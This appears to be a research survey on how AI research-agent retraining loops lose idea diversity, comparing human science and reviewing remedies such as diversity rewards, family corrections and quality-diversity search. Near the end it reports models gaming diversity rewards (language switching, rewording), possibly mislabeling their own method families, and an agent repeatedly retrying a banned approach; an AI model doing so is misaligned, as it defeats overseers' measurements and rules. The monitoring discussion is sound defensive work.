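Both arguments hold only if the expected credit per person falls as an approach becomes crowded. If a popular subject also brings more readers, citations and grants, researchers can gain more by working on it than by moving to a less popular one.

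### Limits on communication

Scientists can also settle on the wrong theory because they hear about one another's results too quickly. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) examines an influential model of this problem by the philosopher Kevin Zollman.

In the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old drug's success rate but think the new drug's could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then updates that confidence using their own results and those of any colleagues they are connected to. Only results from the new drug change anyone's confidence, because everyone already knows how well the old one works.

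If the new drug works for k of n patients, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is better by

(0.501 / 0.499)^(2k − n).

Suppose a doctor is 52% confident that the new drug is better than the old one, then sees it work for 485 of 1,000 patients. This result lowers the odds that the new drug is better by 11%, so the doctor's confidence falls to 49%. The doctor returns to the old drug and stops collecting evidence about the new one. Even though the new drug is better, about 16% of batches this size give results at least this bad.

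If all the doctors share their results, a run of unlucky results can make them all give up on the new drug, and they never discover that it is better. If they form a ring in which each doctor hears from only two others, some are likely to miss the bad results and continue testing. The others may then return to the new drug when they see these later results. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug.

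Rosenstock and colleagues found that this advantage appears only when the problem is hard. With ten doctors, the advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time and disappeared when the drug worked 52.5% of the time. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, fully connected groups chose the better drug in 99.12% of simulations and took 20 rounds on average. Groups connected in a ring always chose it but took 1,977 rounds.

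Withholding results can prevent early agreement, but it also deprives researchers of useful data. Rosenstock and colleagues instead suggest encouraging some researchers to keep testing both options, or requiring more evidence before anyone accepts a conclusion. Either approach would let everyone learn from all the data. Early agreement may well be a danger in a retraining loop, since small teams of agents often compare changes whose effects are barely larger than the noise.

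The more general finding is that groups benefit from transient diversity, a range of opinions that lasts long enough for a fair test and then gives way to agreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many factors that help groups solve problems work this way, including errors in passing on information and people's reluctance to change their habits. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) describes the relationship between network structure and belief as quite complex.

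The standard historical example is also in dispute. Doctors long attributed stomach ulcers to acid, and the idea that bacteria caused them fell out of favor in the mid-20th century before proving largely correct. In the usual account, the idea fell out of favor because a single large study found no bacteria in the stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reexamines that account and its relevance to models like Zollman's.

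### Large fields and their famous papers

In Zollman's model, large communities gather so much evidence that they rarely go wrong. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that large fields have a different problem because nobody can read all the papers. Overloaded reviewers and readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors have a reason to build on famous ones. New ideas also appear so quickly that they compete for attention, and none becomes widely known.

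Chu and Evans analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing its sources, which suggests it had replaced earlier work. The table shows their estimates for fields of different sizes.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years | 0.25 | 0.74 |
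| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Less than 1 year |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

In large fields, the same papers remain the most cited from year to year. The few new papers that join them do so almost immediately, so a good idea has little chance to gain recognition gradually. As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, while the share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

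A field's age could explain part of this pattern, because fields tend to grow as they get older. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a young field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one and grow because of it. They still found that size had an effect after they accounted for time. Experienced researchers also cited famous papers more often as their fields grew, so the change did not come only from new researchers with different habits.

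However, citations measure diversity only indirectly. Two papers can cite the same classic work but investigate unrelated problems. The disruption measure also depends on citation habits, because authors who write longer reference lists are more likely to cite both a paper and its sources. The results are therefore stronger evidence that attention has become concentrated than that researchers are pursuing fewer directions.

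### AI research since 2012

Klinger and colleagues measured research topics more directly. They collected AI papers from a large preprint archive up to August 2020 and identified several hundred topics with software that groups words by how often they appear together. By measures of how evenly papers were spread across topics, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning took off, then leveled off from 2017. The rise of a dominant method therefore broadened the field at first, probably because researchers were applying it to new problems.

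Papers with authors from companies were less varied than the rest, even when the team compared samples of equal size. Companies concentrated on deep learning, the hardware it needs and commercial uses such as advertising. Other researchers gave more attention to health and the ethics of AI. But some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, appeared as narrow as the large companies, although the estimates for individual organizations were imprecise.

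Lu and colleagues also found a turning point in 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. They identified the ten most distinctive keywords in the abstract of each of 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They then calculated the keywords' Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all keywords appear equally often and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient stayed close to 0.26 until 2017 and reached 0.33 by 2025. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to more than 55%.

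Researchers were also moving into AI from the rest of computer science. Lu and colleagues divided the subject into AI, systems and theory, and found that 53.81% of 918,862 moves between the three ended in AI, so more moves went into AI than out of it. The people most likely to switch were already fairly well established, with past output at about the 82nd percentile.

The team tracked individual ideas through the nouns in titles and abstracts. They counted a noun as an active idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom, and again after the transformer, but declined after each jump. Each breakthrough raised the number of ideas the field seemed able to sustain, but the drop that followed was steeper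 the second time. The team found a similar cycle in structural biology after two advances in determining the shapes of proteins.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a larger breakthrough attracts more of a field's attention and leaves less variety for the next one to draw on. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that attention has become concentrated. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers* that researchers can develop new methods using familiar words. A fixed threshold of ten papers is also easier to reach in a year with more papers, so some of the growth in active ideas may reflect the growth of the field. Two completed cycles are too few to establish a trend, and Lu and colleagues say that the period since language models arrived is too short for a firm conclusion.

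Their results also show that AI gains new terms faster than the rest of computer science and loses fewer. So computer science could be concentrating on AI while AI itself remains varied. That would fit Klinger and colleagues' finding that AI's diversity leveled off but did not collapse.

Another dataset suggests that the narrowing started earlier. Bekkerman and colleagues found a long, almost linear decline in topic diversity in computer science, which slowed slightly after 2021. Both teams agree that the field has narrowed, but a steady decline is harder to blame on the transformer than a sudden change in 2017.

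### A filter whose tastes come from its own output

Lu and colleagues also simulated a way in which peer review could narrow a field. Several major AI conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers. In the simulation, five of the 100 scientists each submit about 20 papers per round, and the other 95 submit about two each. Each scientist's chance of being a reviewer is proportional to

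1 + ρ × the number of papers submitted,

where ρ sets how closely reviewing duties follow submissions.

The five prolific scientists do 5% of the reviewing on average when ρ is 0 and about 31% when it is 3. Reviewers prefer papers that resemble their own research, and each scientist's research moves toward their own accepted papers. The prolific scientists' preferences therefore influence what everyone else can publish. Accepted papers clustered around fewer topics as ρ increased.

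Lu and colleagues present their simulation as showing that the effect is possible, not as a forecast. They chose the settings by hand, and the simulated papers vary along only two dimensions. The simulation has the same feedback as a retraining loop whose judge learns from recently accepted ideas, and it shows that human reviewers can create this feedback without AI.

### Scientists who use AI tools

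Hao and colleagues used 41.3 million papers to compare scientists who use AI with those who do not. They trained a language model to identify AI use from titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. They then drew batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered in an embedding built for scientific text. The median diameter of those areas was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

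Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that work used AI. They interpret this as many researchers gathering around a popular result without building on each other's work, which makes duplicated work more likely.

The papers that cited an AI paper covered a range 3.46% wider on average than those citing other papers, so the narrower range did not come from AI papers inspiring narrower follow-up work. The team found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding made little difference. This suggests that scientists may be choosing questions that suit AI.

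These figures compare two groups of papers, one of which is less than 1% of the total, so they do not show that AI made science 4.63% narrower. Papers that share any technique may look alike in an embedding because their abstracts describe similar methods. A comparison with papers that share another tool, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the difference is specific to AI. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

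In their data, researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Some of that difference may be because successful scientists were more likely to adopt AI. But if crowded, data-rich subjects do bring more credit, competition for credit will concentrate researchers in those subjects, contrary to the theory that it spreads them out.

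Evidence on chatbots is newer and more mixed. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that the spread of 39 million papers narrowed after ChatGPT's release, and that a growing share of papers contained no null statements. This is consistent with chatbots passing on their neglect of null hypotheses. But Bekkerman and colleagues found almost no change in topic diversity in physics or mathematics. Both teams compared the years before and after chatbots appeared, so neither result separates the effect of chatbots from that of other changes, such as the shift in research priorities after the pandemic.

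None of these studies observed what a broader field would have discovered, and Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient. They are concerned about whether a field keeps enough variety to build a new approach once the current one stops producing progress.

### What renews a field

Fields can regain variety when people from outside enter them. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in 2019 by studying what happened after leading life scientists died while still active. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the science, so their study is closer to an experiment than most research on the subject.

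After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published less in that scientist's area, while outsiders who had never worked with the scientist published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The economists who studied this pattern concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader. Presumably the good ideas already existed, but the people who had them were working in other areas.

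The result fits March's simulation, in which newcomers helped because they knew different things. It also shows that a field can exclude outsiders without rejecting their papers, since some never submit any, and acceptance rates don't measure this.

Newcomers do not always broaden a field. Most of the researchers who changed subject in Lu and colleagues' data moved to the dominant subject. Newcomers help when they bring knowledge that a field lacks, but they can make concentration worse when they come because the field is already successful.

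Researchers can also renew a field by combining a leading approach with one that has gone out of fashion. Klinger and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which combined deep learning with older tree search methods and defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Programmers could do this because people still understood tree search. If the field had stopped teaching it, they would have had to rediscover it first.

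### How a retraining loop differs

Thousands of researchers do not make thousands of independent judgments, because they share textbooks, teachers and fashions. A standard formula for averages shows how much this matters. If every pair among n judgments has a correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, a thousand judgments are worth about 20. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two, and adding another thousand makes almost no difference. These correlations are only illustrations, but copies of one model probably agree with each other much more than people do. Even different models tended to reject the same recommendations when Trehan and Chopra tested their research taste.

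People also know things they have not published. A chemist may remember that a reaction behaved strangely years ago, and a doctor may have seen patients who do not fit the accepted theory. Each can follow up the observation without convincing anyone else first. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so they differ only in their instructions, the files they can read and the randomness in generating text. Unpublished knowledge has a drawback, though, because scientists who never report their failures leave others to repeat them.

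The training loop also assigns credit differently from human science. If 100 of the 128 ideas in one of Si and colleagues' batches had been identical, each would still have earned its full score. A rarer idea with a slightly lower score could have fallen below the batch average, and training would then have made it rarer still. A human scientist might choose that weaker idea because nobody else was working on it, but the loop's reward gives the model no such reason.

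Outsiders enter a human research field without anyone planning it. Students arrive with new interests, people move between subjects, and leaders eventually retire or die. When a model trains on its own accepted ideas, the loop receives new knowledge only if its developers choose to add data, replace the model or let it search the literature. They can do any of these much faster than a university can replace its professors.

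The training loop runs much faster than a human research field. In Si and colleagues' experiment, two themes came to dominate the model's ideas over 68 rounds. At 25 minutes per experiment, those rounds take about 28 hours if all the runs in a round happen at once. If a human field had the same bias and each round took a year, the same change would take 68 years. Outsiders would have time to enter, and several generations of students could notice what the field was missing.

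Finally, human researchers can take rejected work elsewhere. Suppose each journal accepts 30% of familiar papers and 10% of unfamiliar ones that are equally good. With only one journal, familiar papers are three times as likely to appear. If authors can try five journals that judge independently, 83% of the familiar papers and 41% of the unfamiliar ones eventually appear, so familiar papers are about twice as likely to appear. With ten journals, they are about 1.5 times as likely. Resubmission protects variety less if the journals use the same reviewers or share the same tastes, and it can't protect variety in a loop with a single filter that discards what it rejects.

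Rejected papers can also survive in preprints, theses and their authors' memories, and those authors may keep working on the ideas for years. A loop that saves its rejected ideas keeps a record of them, as a preprint does, but it has no equivalent of the author who persists, because training has made the model less likely to return to those ideas on its own.

### Whether a loop would do worse than people

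Most of these differences suggest that an unmanaged loop would narrow faster than a human field. The protections in a human field also depend on one another. Independent researchers keep a neglected idea alive, alternative journals let them publish it, and the hope of being first gives them a reason to persist. If one model does the research and one filter judges it, all three protections disappear together. Running several loops in competing companies would restore some independence, but if their models learned from similar data, counting the loops would overstate how much.

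The first argument for the loop is that human fields manage their own variety poorly. Researchers needed decades of publications to detect the changes that Chu and Evans describe, and they still disagree about when computer science began to narrow. A loop's developers can count the research directions in every batch of ideas, including the rejected ones. They can also test whether the filter caused a change by rerunning the same round with a different filter. If the model has lost a direction, they can restore a copy saved before the loss.

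Developers can also change the incentives in a training loop without threatening anyone's career. Starting in the next round, they can reward the model for a negative result or an unpopular idea. In human research, Chu and Evans think that large fields might benefit from fewer papers but consider a reduction impractical, because scientists who published less would damage their own prospects and their students'.

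In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) argue that the designers of a large population of research agents can vary the proportion of risk-takers and measure the effect, whereas no funder can repeat a decade of science with more risk-takers. They gave some of their agents the role of avoiding approaches that others had taken, then asked the population to improve how language models learn from text. The work still converged on one technique, which builds a large model from a smaller trained one. Later requests for proposals, written in response to the agents' papers, also became narrower, although an open request eventually drew proposals on other topics. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with an unorganized population using the same computing power, so it is unclear whether the roles reduced the convergence.

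A loop's owners may have no reason to change its incentives, even if they can. Exploration costs money now and may pay off much later, possibly for a competitor. Companies already produce a narrower range of AI research than other organizations, according to Klinger and colleagues, and they also run many of the most capable models. If they optimize a loop for their next product, it could stay narrow even if it would be easy to broaden.

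## Ways to keep a retraining loop varied, and what they cost

Developers can change a retraining loop's training data, scores or prompts to help keep its ideas varied, but each remedy addresses only some causes of narrowing. For example, keeping old data does not stop a filter from favoring one research direction, and a fairer score cannot help a direction that no longer appears in the model's samples.

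### Protecting rare ideas

Keeping the ideas from every earlier round slows sampling drift, and in linear regression it also keeps a model's error bounded. But the training set then grows every round, and the old ideas pull the model toward outdated methods. Outside data can add research directions that the loop's first sample missed, but people produce new work slowly.

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested a method that takes less compute, for loops with no outside data. In each of six rounds, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 80 documents on the same 40 topics, and Mitchell fine-tuned it on half of the documents. When that half was chosen for the least internal repetition, the final model used 42% more distinct three-word phrases and a 30% larger vocabulary than when it was chosen at random.

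This did not protect the model's abilities. Accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test fell from 73% to about 65% with either selection method. The filter also evaluates each document separately, so it would accept a hundred lively descriptions of the same research method.

Removing duplicates reduces repetition between documents. Suppose 90 of 100 accepted ideas propose parameter averaging, and the other ten each come from a different direction. Keeping one copy of each idea raises every rare direction's share from 1% to 9%. However, the training set becomes much smaller, and the filter can miss paraphrased duplicates. The program-search system in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) rejects near-copies before running them, which also saves computing time. On a circle-packing problem, it did much better with this check than without it.

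### Archives of failed ideas

Developers can use an archive of failures to stop agents from repeating mistakes, or to keep neglected ideas available for another attempt. Most recent systems emphasize the first use. In *ARIS* (2026), the agent reads a ban list of rejected ideas, in a summary of at most 8,000 characters, before proposing anything new. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a similar memory of promising and failed directions. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), a separate agent writes each record from the failed run's files, so the record does not depend on the failed agent's account. The next agent must accept or reject each record and explain why.

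Agents do not always use such records well. In one system described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions included a warning that this had failed and a rule against trying it again. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found a related problem in visual puzzles, where 79% of retries ended in the same dead end as before. In their notes, the agents blamed slips such as a click that did not register, and never identified the real cause.

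A ban list can also rule out a good idea after one failed attempt. Suppose a coding agent fails to implement 40% of sound ideas. Banning every idea that fails once would remove 40% of the sound ones, while waiting for three independent failures would remove 6.4%. The extra runs take computing time. Recording the cause of each failure takes less, and lets developers retry an idea when a better coding agent becomes available.

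### Capping a direction's share

The most direct way to limit selection is to cap each direction's share of the training data, but a cap works poorly once a loop has narrowed. By the last round of Si and colleagues' experiment, two themes accounted for 119 of 128 ideas. A cap of 25% per theme would have left at most 17 ideas to train on, four from each of the two themes and the nine outside them. Giving the rare ideas more weight would avoid discarding data, but the model would then rely heavily on nine examples, some of them probably bad.

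### Rewarding quality and diversity together

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that builds diversity into the reward.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in the main experiments.
2. A classifier trained on human judgments decides whether each pair of answers means essentially the same thing, and the algorithm groups equivalent answers together.
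3. Each answer gets a diversity score, which is the fraction of the other answers that differ from it.
4. A reward model scores the answer's quality, and the algorithm multiplies the two scores.
5. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average products more probable.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3. The other two jokes each score 1. If the puns each have a quality of 0.9, their reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A distinct joke earns more than that if its quality is 0.7, but not if its quality is 0.3.

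The same rule would make a research direction less rewarding as it became crowded, much as shared credit does in Kitcher's account of human science. Suppose ideas in direction A have an average quality of 0.5, those in direction B average 0.4, and the classifier treats all ideas in one direction as equivalent. If A's share of ideas is p and B has the rest, the average reward is about 0.5 × (1 − p) for ideas in A and 0.4 × p for ideas in B. These are equal when p is 5/9, so an idealized loop would settle at about 56% A and 44% B instead of moving entirely to A. A third direction with an average quality of 0.1 would still disappear, because its average reward would be at most 0.1, compared with about 0.22 for A and B.

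In Li and colleagues' tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training for quality alone cut the number of distinct answers on a diversity benchmark from 5.28 to 2.08. With DARLING, which multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, the number was 5.49. DARLING also won 55.2% of quality comparisons on another benchmark, against 48.7% for quality-only training. On competition mathematics, it raised the share of problems that two Qwen models solved within 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 percentage points over quality-only training. Adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them, but the team had to put them on a common scale.

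DARLING multiplies an answer's quality score by its diversity score, so a worthless answer gets no reward, however unusual it is. In research, a good idea whose code crashes also gets no reward, so DARLING would reduce crowding without removing the penalty on directions that are hard to implement.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares DARLING with MoDA on two scientific tasks: proposing a hypothesis from data, and writing the title and abstract of a possible future paper. MoDA uses one model to answer under six numbered roles. It gives each answer a bonus for its distance from the nearest other answer, but only if the answer's quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off. Diversity is the mean pairwise distance between answers.

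| Training | Hypotheses: diversity | Hypotheses: quality | Abstracts: diversity | Abstracts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.144 | 4.03 | 0.155 | 4.25 |
| DARLING, chat prompts | 0.205 | 3.73 | 0.192 | 4.03 |
| DARLING, mixed prompts | 0.222 | 3.44 | 0.541 | 2.33 |
| MoDA | 0.547 | 3.80 | 0.176 | 3.96 |

Every method lowered quality on both tasks. MoDA made hypotheses much more varied with a modest loss of quality but hardly changed the abstracts. The method that most increased the diversity of abstracts lowered their quality score by almost half. None of the models had trained on these tasks, so training on research ideas might give better results.

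### Correcting scores by family of method

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained models on research ideas, using past changes to Alibaba's recommender system and to a public program for training small language models quickly. They first fine-tuned a model on successful changes, then used reinforcement learning with a judge that predicted whether a proposed change would work.

Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrated the ideas on a few families of methods, and more accurate judges increased the concentration. As the judge's accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 67% to 83%, the largest family's share rose from 49.1% to 58.8% to 62.5%. A more accurate judge identifies the currently favored family more reliably, so training moves toward it more consistently.

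The team's remedy labels each idea with its family and subtracts a correction from its reward:

correction = β × s × (family's average reward − average over families) / σ.

Here β sets the strength of the correction, s is the spread of rewards in the current batch, and σ is the spread of the family averages. The best idea in each family is exempt from it. Suppose a favored family's ideas score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and the correction subtracts 0.10. The scores become 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60, so an idea scoring 0.70 from an average family now beats all but the best of them.

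The table shows results on the public program, where the model wrote eight ideas for each test question. A set of eight counted as a match if any idea in it belonged to the same family as the change people had adopted.

| Training | Families among eight ideas | Largest family's share | Questions with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.68 | 41.5% | 18 of 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.00 | 62.1% | 16 of 23 |
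| With a bonus for less predictable wording | 3.00 | 64.3% | 18 of 23 |
| With the family correction | 3.79 | 33.5% | 21 of 23 |

The matches are weak evidence of quality because there were only five families, so a model could match every question by proposing one idea from each. The recommender system provided a better test because a coding agent implemented and ran the ideas. The correction raised the success rate of the top-ranked idea only from 68% to 69%, but it raised the chance that at least one of the top three worked from 79% to 83%. This is what we would expect if the extra variety supplied useful alternatives.

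The correction requires a sensible list of families, and it penalizes a family that is truly better. It also uses average rewards from a fixed set of ideas, and those averages can become outdated once a family has yielded its best results.

### Prompting for different ideas

Changing the prompt takes less compute than retraining. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* tested prompts for stories, slogans and unusual uses of everyday objects. Asking the model to make each answer different from others it might give raised the mean pairwise distance between answers by 0.04 to 0.06 and used about 10% more tokens.

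Asking the model for five broad directions first, then dividing 150 answers equally among them, produced a larger gain. Combined with the instruction to stand out, this raised the distance by 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4, it used 1.6 times as many tokens as ordinary prompting. Showing the model earlier answers and asking for something different achieved about the same gain but used 3.7 times as many. However, the method is limited to directions the model thinks of, and in Wen and colleagues' preliminary tests, Claude's own research ideas leaned heavily toward self-training.

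Using several models in the loop can bring in ideas that one model would rarely propose. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that ideas pooled from different models were nearly as varied as human ideas. Running several models makes the loop more complicated, though, and training them all on the same accepted ideas could gradually remove the differences between them.

Conversation between agents can increase or reduce the diversity of their ideas. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer exchanges and more varied personas all increased the diversity of research ideas. But *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that interaction can make agents converge too early. According to Mitchell, the most effective remedy in that paper was to have agents write independently before seeing one another's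 work.

### Dividing directions among researchers

Separate starting directions helped Wen and colleagues' agents, and a similar approach can coordinate the suggestions that an AI system gives to many people. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, built profiles of 95 AI researchers from their biographies and publications. A language model proposed five directions for each person and scored how well each one suited them. The system then chose one direction per person, using the score

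fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already chosen.

A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.66, so it ranks below one with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.50, which scores 0.68.

Compared with giving everyone their best-fitting direction, coordinating the assignments lowered the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbor from 0.663 to 0.608. Average fit fell only from 0.774 to 0.773, because most people had several suitable options. When Xu and colleagues used a stronger model to propose the directions, the best-fitting ones were more alike, so coordination may matter more with better models. A model judged the fit, and nobody carried out the projects.

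### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search keeps the best idea of each kind instead of the best ideas overall. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible ideas into cells on a map. A new idea enters the archive if its cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring idea.

Suppose a map has three columns for research directions and two rows for short and long programs. Six programs arrive in order.

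| New program | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short optimizer change | 70 | Fills an empty cell |
| Short optimizer change | 72 | Replaces the 70 |
| Short optimizer change | 71 | Discarded |
| Long self-training program | 55 | Fills an empty cell |
| Short data filter | 60 | Fills an empty cell |
| Revised self-training program, still long | 74 | Replaces the 55 |

After five programs, a search that kept the three highest scores would hold only optimizer changes and would have discarded the self-training program that later became the best. *GAE* (2026) measures progress by the sum of the scores in all filled cells. Here, the last program raises that sum from 187 to 206. The sum never falls, because only a better program can replace an existing one.

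According to *MadEvolve* (2026), this kind of search has become a core part of systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly edits programs. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, also runs several separate populations and occasionally moves programs between them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a version whose map uses program length and distance between code embeddings. These are easy to calculate but are poor substitutes for research directions, because a short and a long version of the same method could occupy two cells.

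Most of these systems use the archive to choose what goes into the next prompt, but *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to build a varied set of problems for a language model to train on. A research loop could similarly train on one idea per cell, which would prevent a popular direction from filling the data with copies.

The main drawback is the computing time spent on weak cells. Detailed maps also become impractical, since five features with ten levels each produce 100,000 cells. When experiments are noisy, a program that scores well by chance can keep its cell over better ones, so developers need to rerun the current leaders. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) concludes that no way of organizing these searches is always best.

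### Institutions for AI researchers

Larger populations of agents need some way to decide which ideas get computing time. Asaria and colleagues propose using institutions modeled on those of science. Lead agents, each directing a group of others, compete for grants from a limited pool of computing credit. Some leaders avoid approaches others have taken, some extend successful work, and skeptics try to refute published results. A human sets the budget and issues calls for proposals but does not assign tasks.

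Several of the rules address causes of narrowing. An agent that declines a call must write down its argument against the work, so objections stay on record. Agents share results at periodic conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead. If reviewers can see reputations, a lottery decides among proposals near the funding line, which limits the advantage of early success.

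The first deployment had about 10,000 agents and drew about 150 proposals. Three model judges scored each proposal, one for method, one for value and one for boldness, but the work still converged on one technique. The boldness scores were about 12 points lower than the others on a 100-point scale, either because bold proposals were rare or because that judge was too harsh. One small call attracted almost a hundred proposals, so reviewing can become a substantial burden when proposals take almost no effort to write.

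MACC rewards agents for submitting results and for reproducing those of others, while ClawdLab has agents review tasks within a laboratory before committing resources to them. Both designs change what research the agents pursue, but neither would stop a model's ideas from becoming less varied if developers then trained it only on the funded work.

### What to monitor, and how a score can be gamed

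Developers should measure the spread of research directions in each round's proposals, accepted ideas and final training set. If the accepted ideas are less varied than the proposals, the filter is probably reducing diversity. Training is a likely cause if the proposals themselves become less varied from one round to the next, with the same prompts and sample size.

Measures of wording can miss a loss of research diversity. During Zou and colleagues' reinforcement learning, vocabulary measures changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of method diversity worsened by 18% to 29%.

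Developers need several rounds of evidence to conclude that a model has lost a research direction. A direction that makes up 1% of the model's ideas has a 28% chance of being absent from one batch of 128, but only a 0.2% chance of being absent from five in a row. By then a lost direction may be hard to recover, so developers should save a copy of the model every round.

A diversity measure becomes less reliable once it is part of the reward. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences on mathematics problems, the model often switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% when only correctness was rewarded. Rewording an idea would similarly get around Si and colleagues' penalty for word overlap. MoDA subtracts points for excessive length, switching languages and copying role labels into the answer.

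Labels for families of methods are harder to game, but a model that writes its own labels, as in Zou and colleagues' public benchmark, could still call an optimizer change an architecture change. It is safer to have a separate model label the code that ran, without seeing the proposal, and to keep at least one diversity measure out of the reward. People should also read a random sample of ideas, including rejected ones.

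### Which remedies have been tested on research

| Remedy | Tests on research ideas or programs | Tests on other material |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping old data or filtering out repetition | Rejection of near-copies in a program search | Regression, images and general text |
| Joint quality and diversity rewards | Hypotheses and abstracts, without experiments; program changes, with experiments, in one short run that penalized word overlap | Chat, creative writing and mathematics |
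| Correction by family of method | Program changes, some with real experiments | None described here |
| Asking for answers that stand out | None described here | Stories, slogans and uses of objects |
| Assigning directions | Experiments by AI agents, and suggestions for 95 people | Stories, slogans and uses of objects |
| Quality-diversity search | Program search | Robotics and games |
| Institutions | One deployment, without a control group | None described here |

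None of these tests retrained a model on its own accepted research ideas for many rounds with a remedy and again without one. Si and colleagues tried the word-overlap penalty but stopped that run early. Zou and colleagues' system made 20 successive improvements to the recommender over two weeks, and the correction raised the recommender's main accuracy measure by a further 4.2%. But the model had learned from past changes in code repositories, not from successive rounds of its own ideas.

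### When variety wastes computing time

The main objection to all these remedies is that they use computing time on ideas that will probably fail. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the budget and on how likely the favored direction is to stop working.

Suppose each attempt in a favored direction has a 5% chance of success and each attempt in an unusual direction has a 1% chance, all independent. With 100 attempts, using 20 of them on unusual directions lowers the chance of at least one success only from 99.4% to 98.6%. If there is a 30% chance that the favored direction is exhausted and every attempt in it will fail, using those 20 attempts on unusual directions raises the chance of at least one success from 70% to 75%.

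The objection holds when there are only ten attempts. Using two of them on unusual directions lowers the chance of success from 28% to 25%, even if the favored direction is just as likely to be exhausted. Variety is therefore hardest to justify when each experiment is expensive and the favored direction is still producing results.

Tests of research agents also suggest that the value of variety depends on the task. *FML-bench* (2025) found that agents with more varied ideas did better on five machine-learning tasks, with a correlation as high as 0.84. The correlation was slightly negative on at least two other tasks, though too weak to rule out chance. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) found that the idea-generating stages of end-to-end AI scientists produced the most feasible ideas in its comparison, but that The AI Scientist produced the least original ones when run with GPT-5.4.

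Developers can limit the compute spent on unusual ideas by testing them in small experiments first and giving more time to those that show promise. This works poorly for ideas that help only at large scale, because a small experiment would reject them. Developers who rely on small experiments therefore need to reserve some compute for longer runs, including a few for ideas that did not do well at first.
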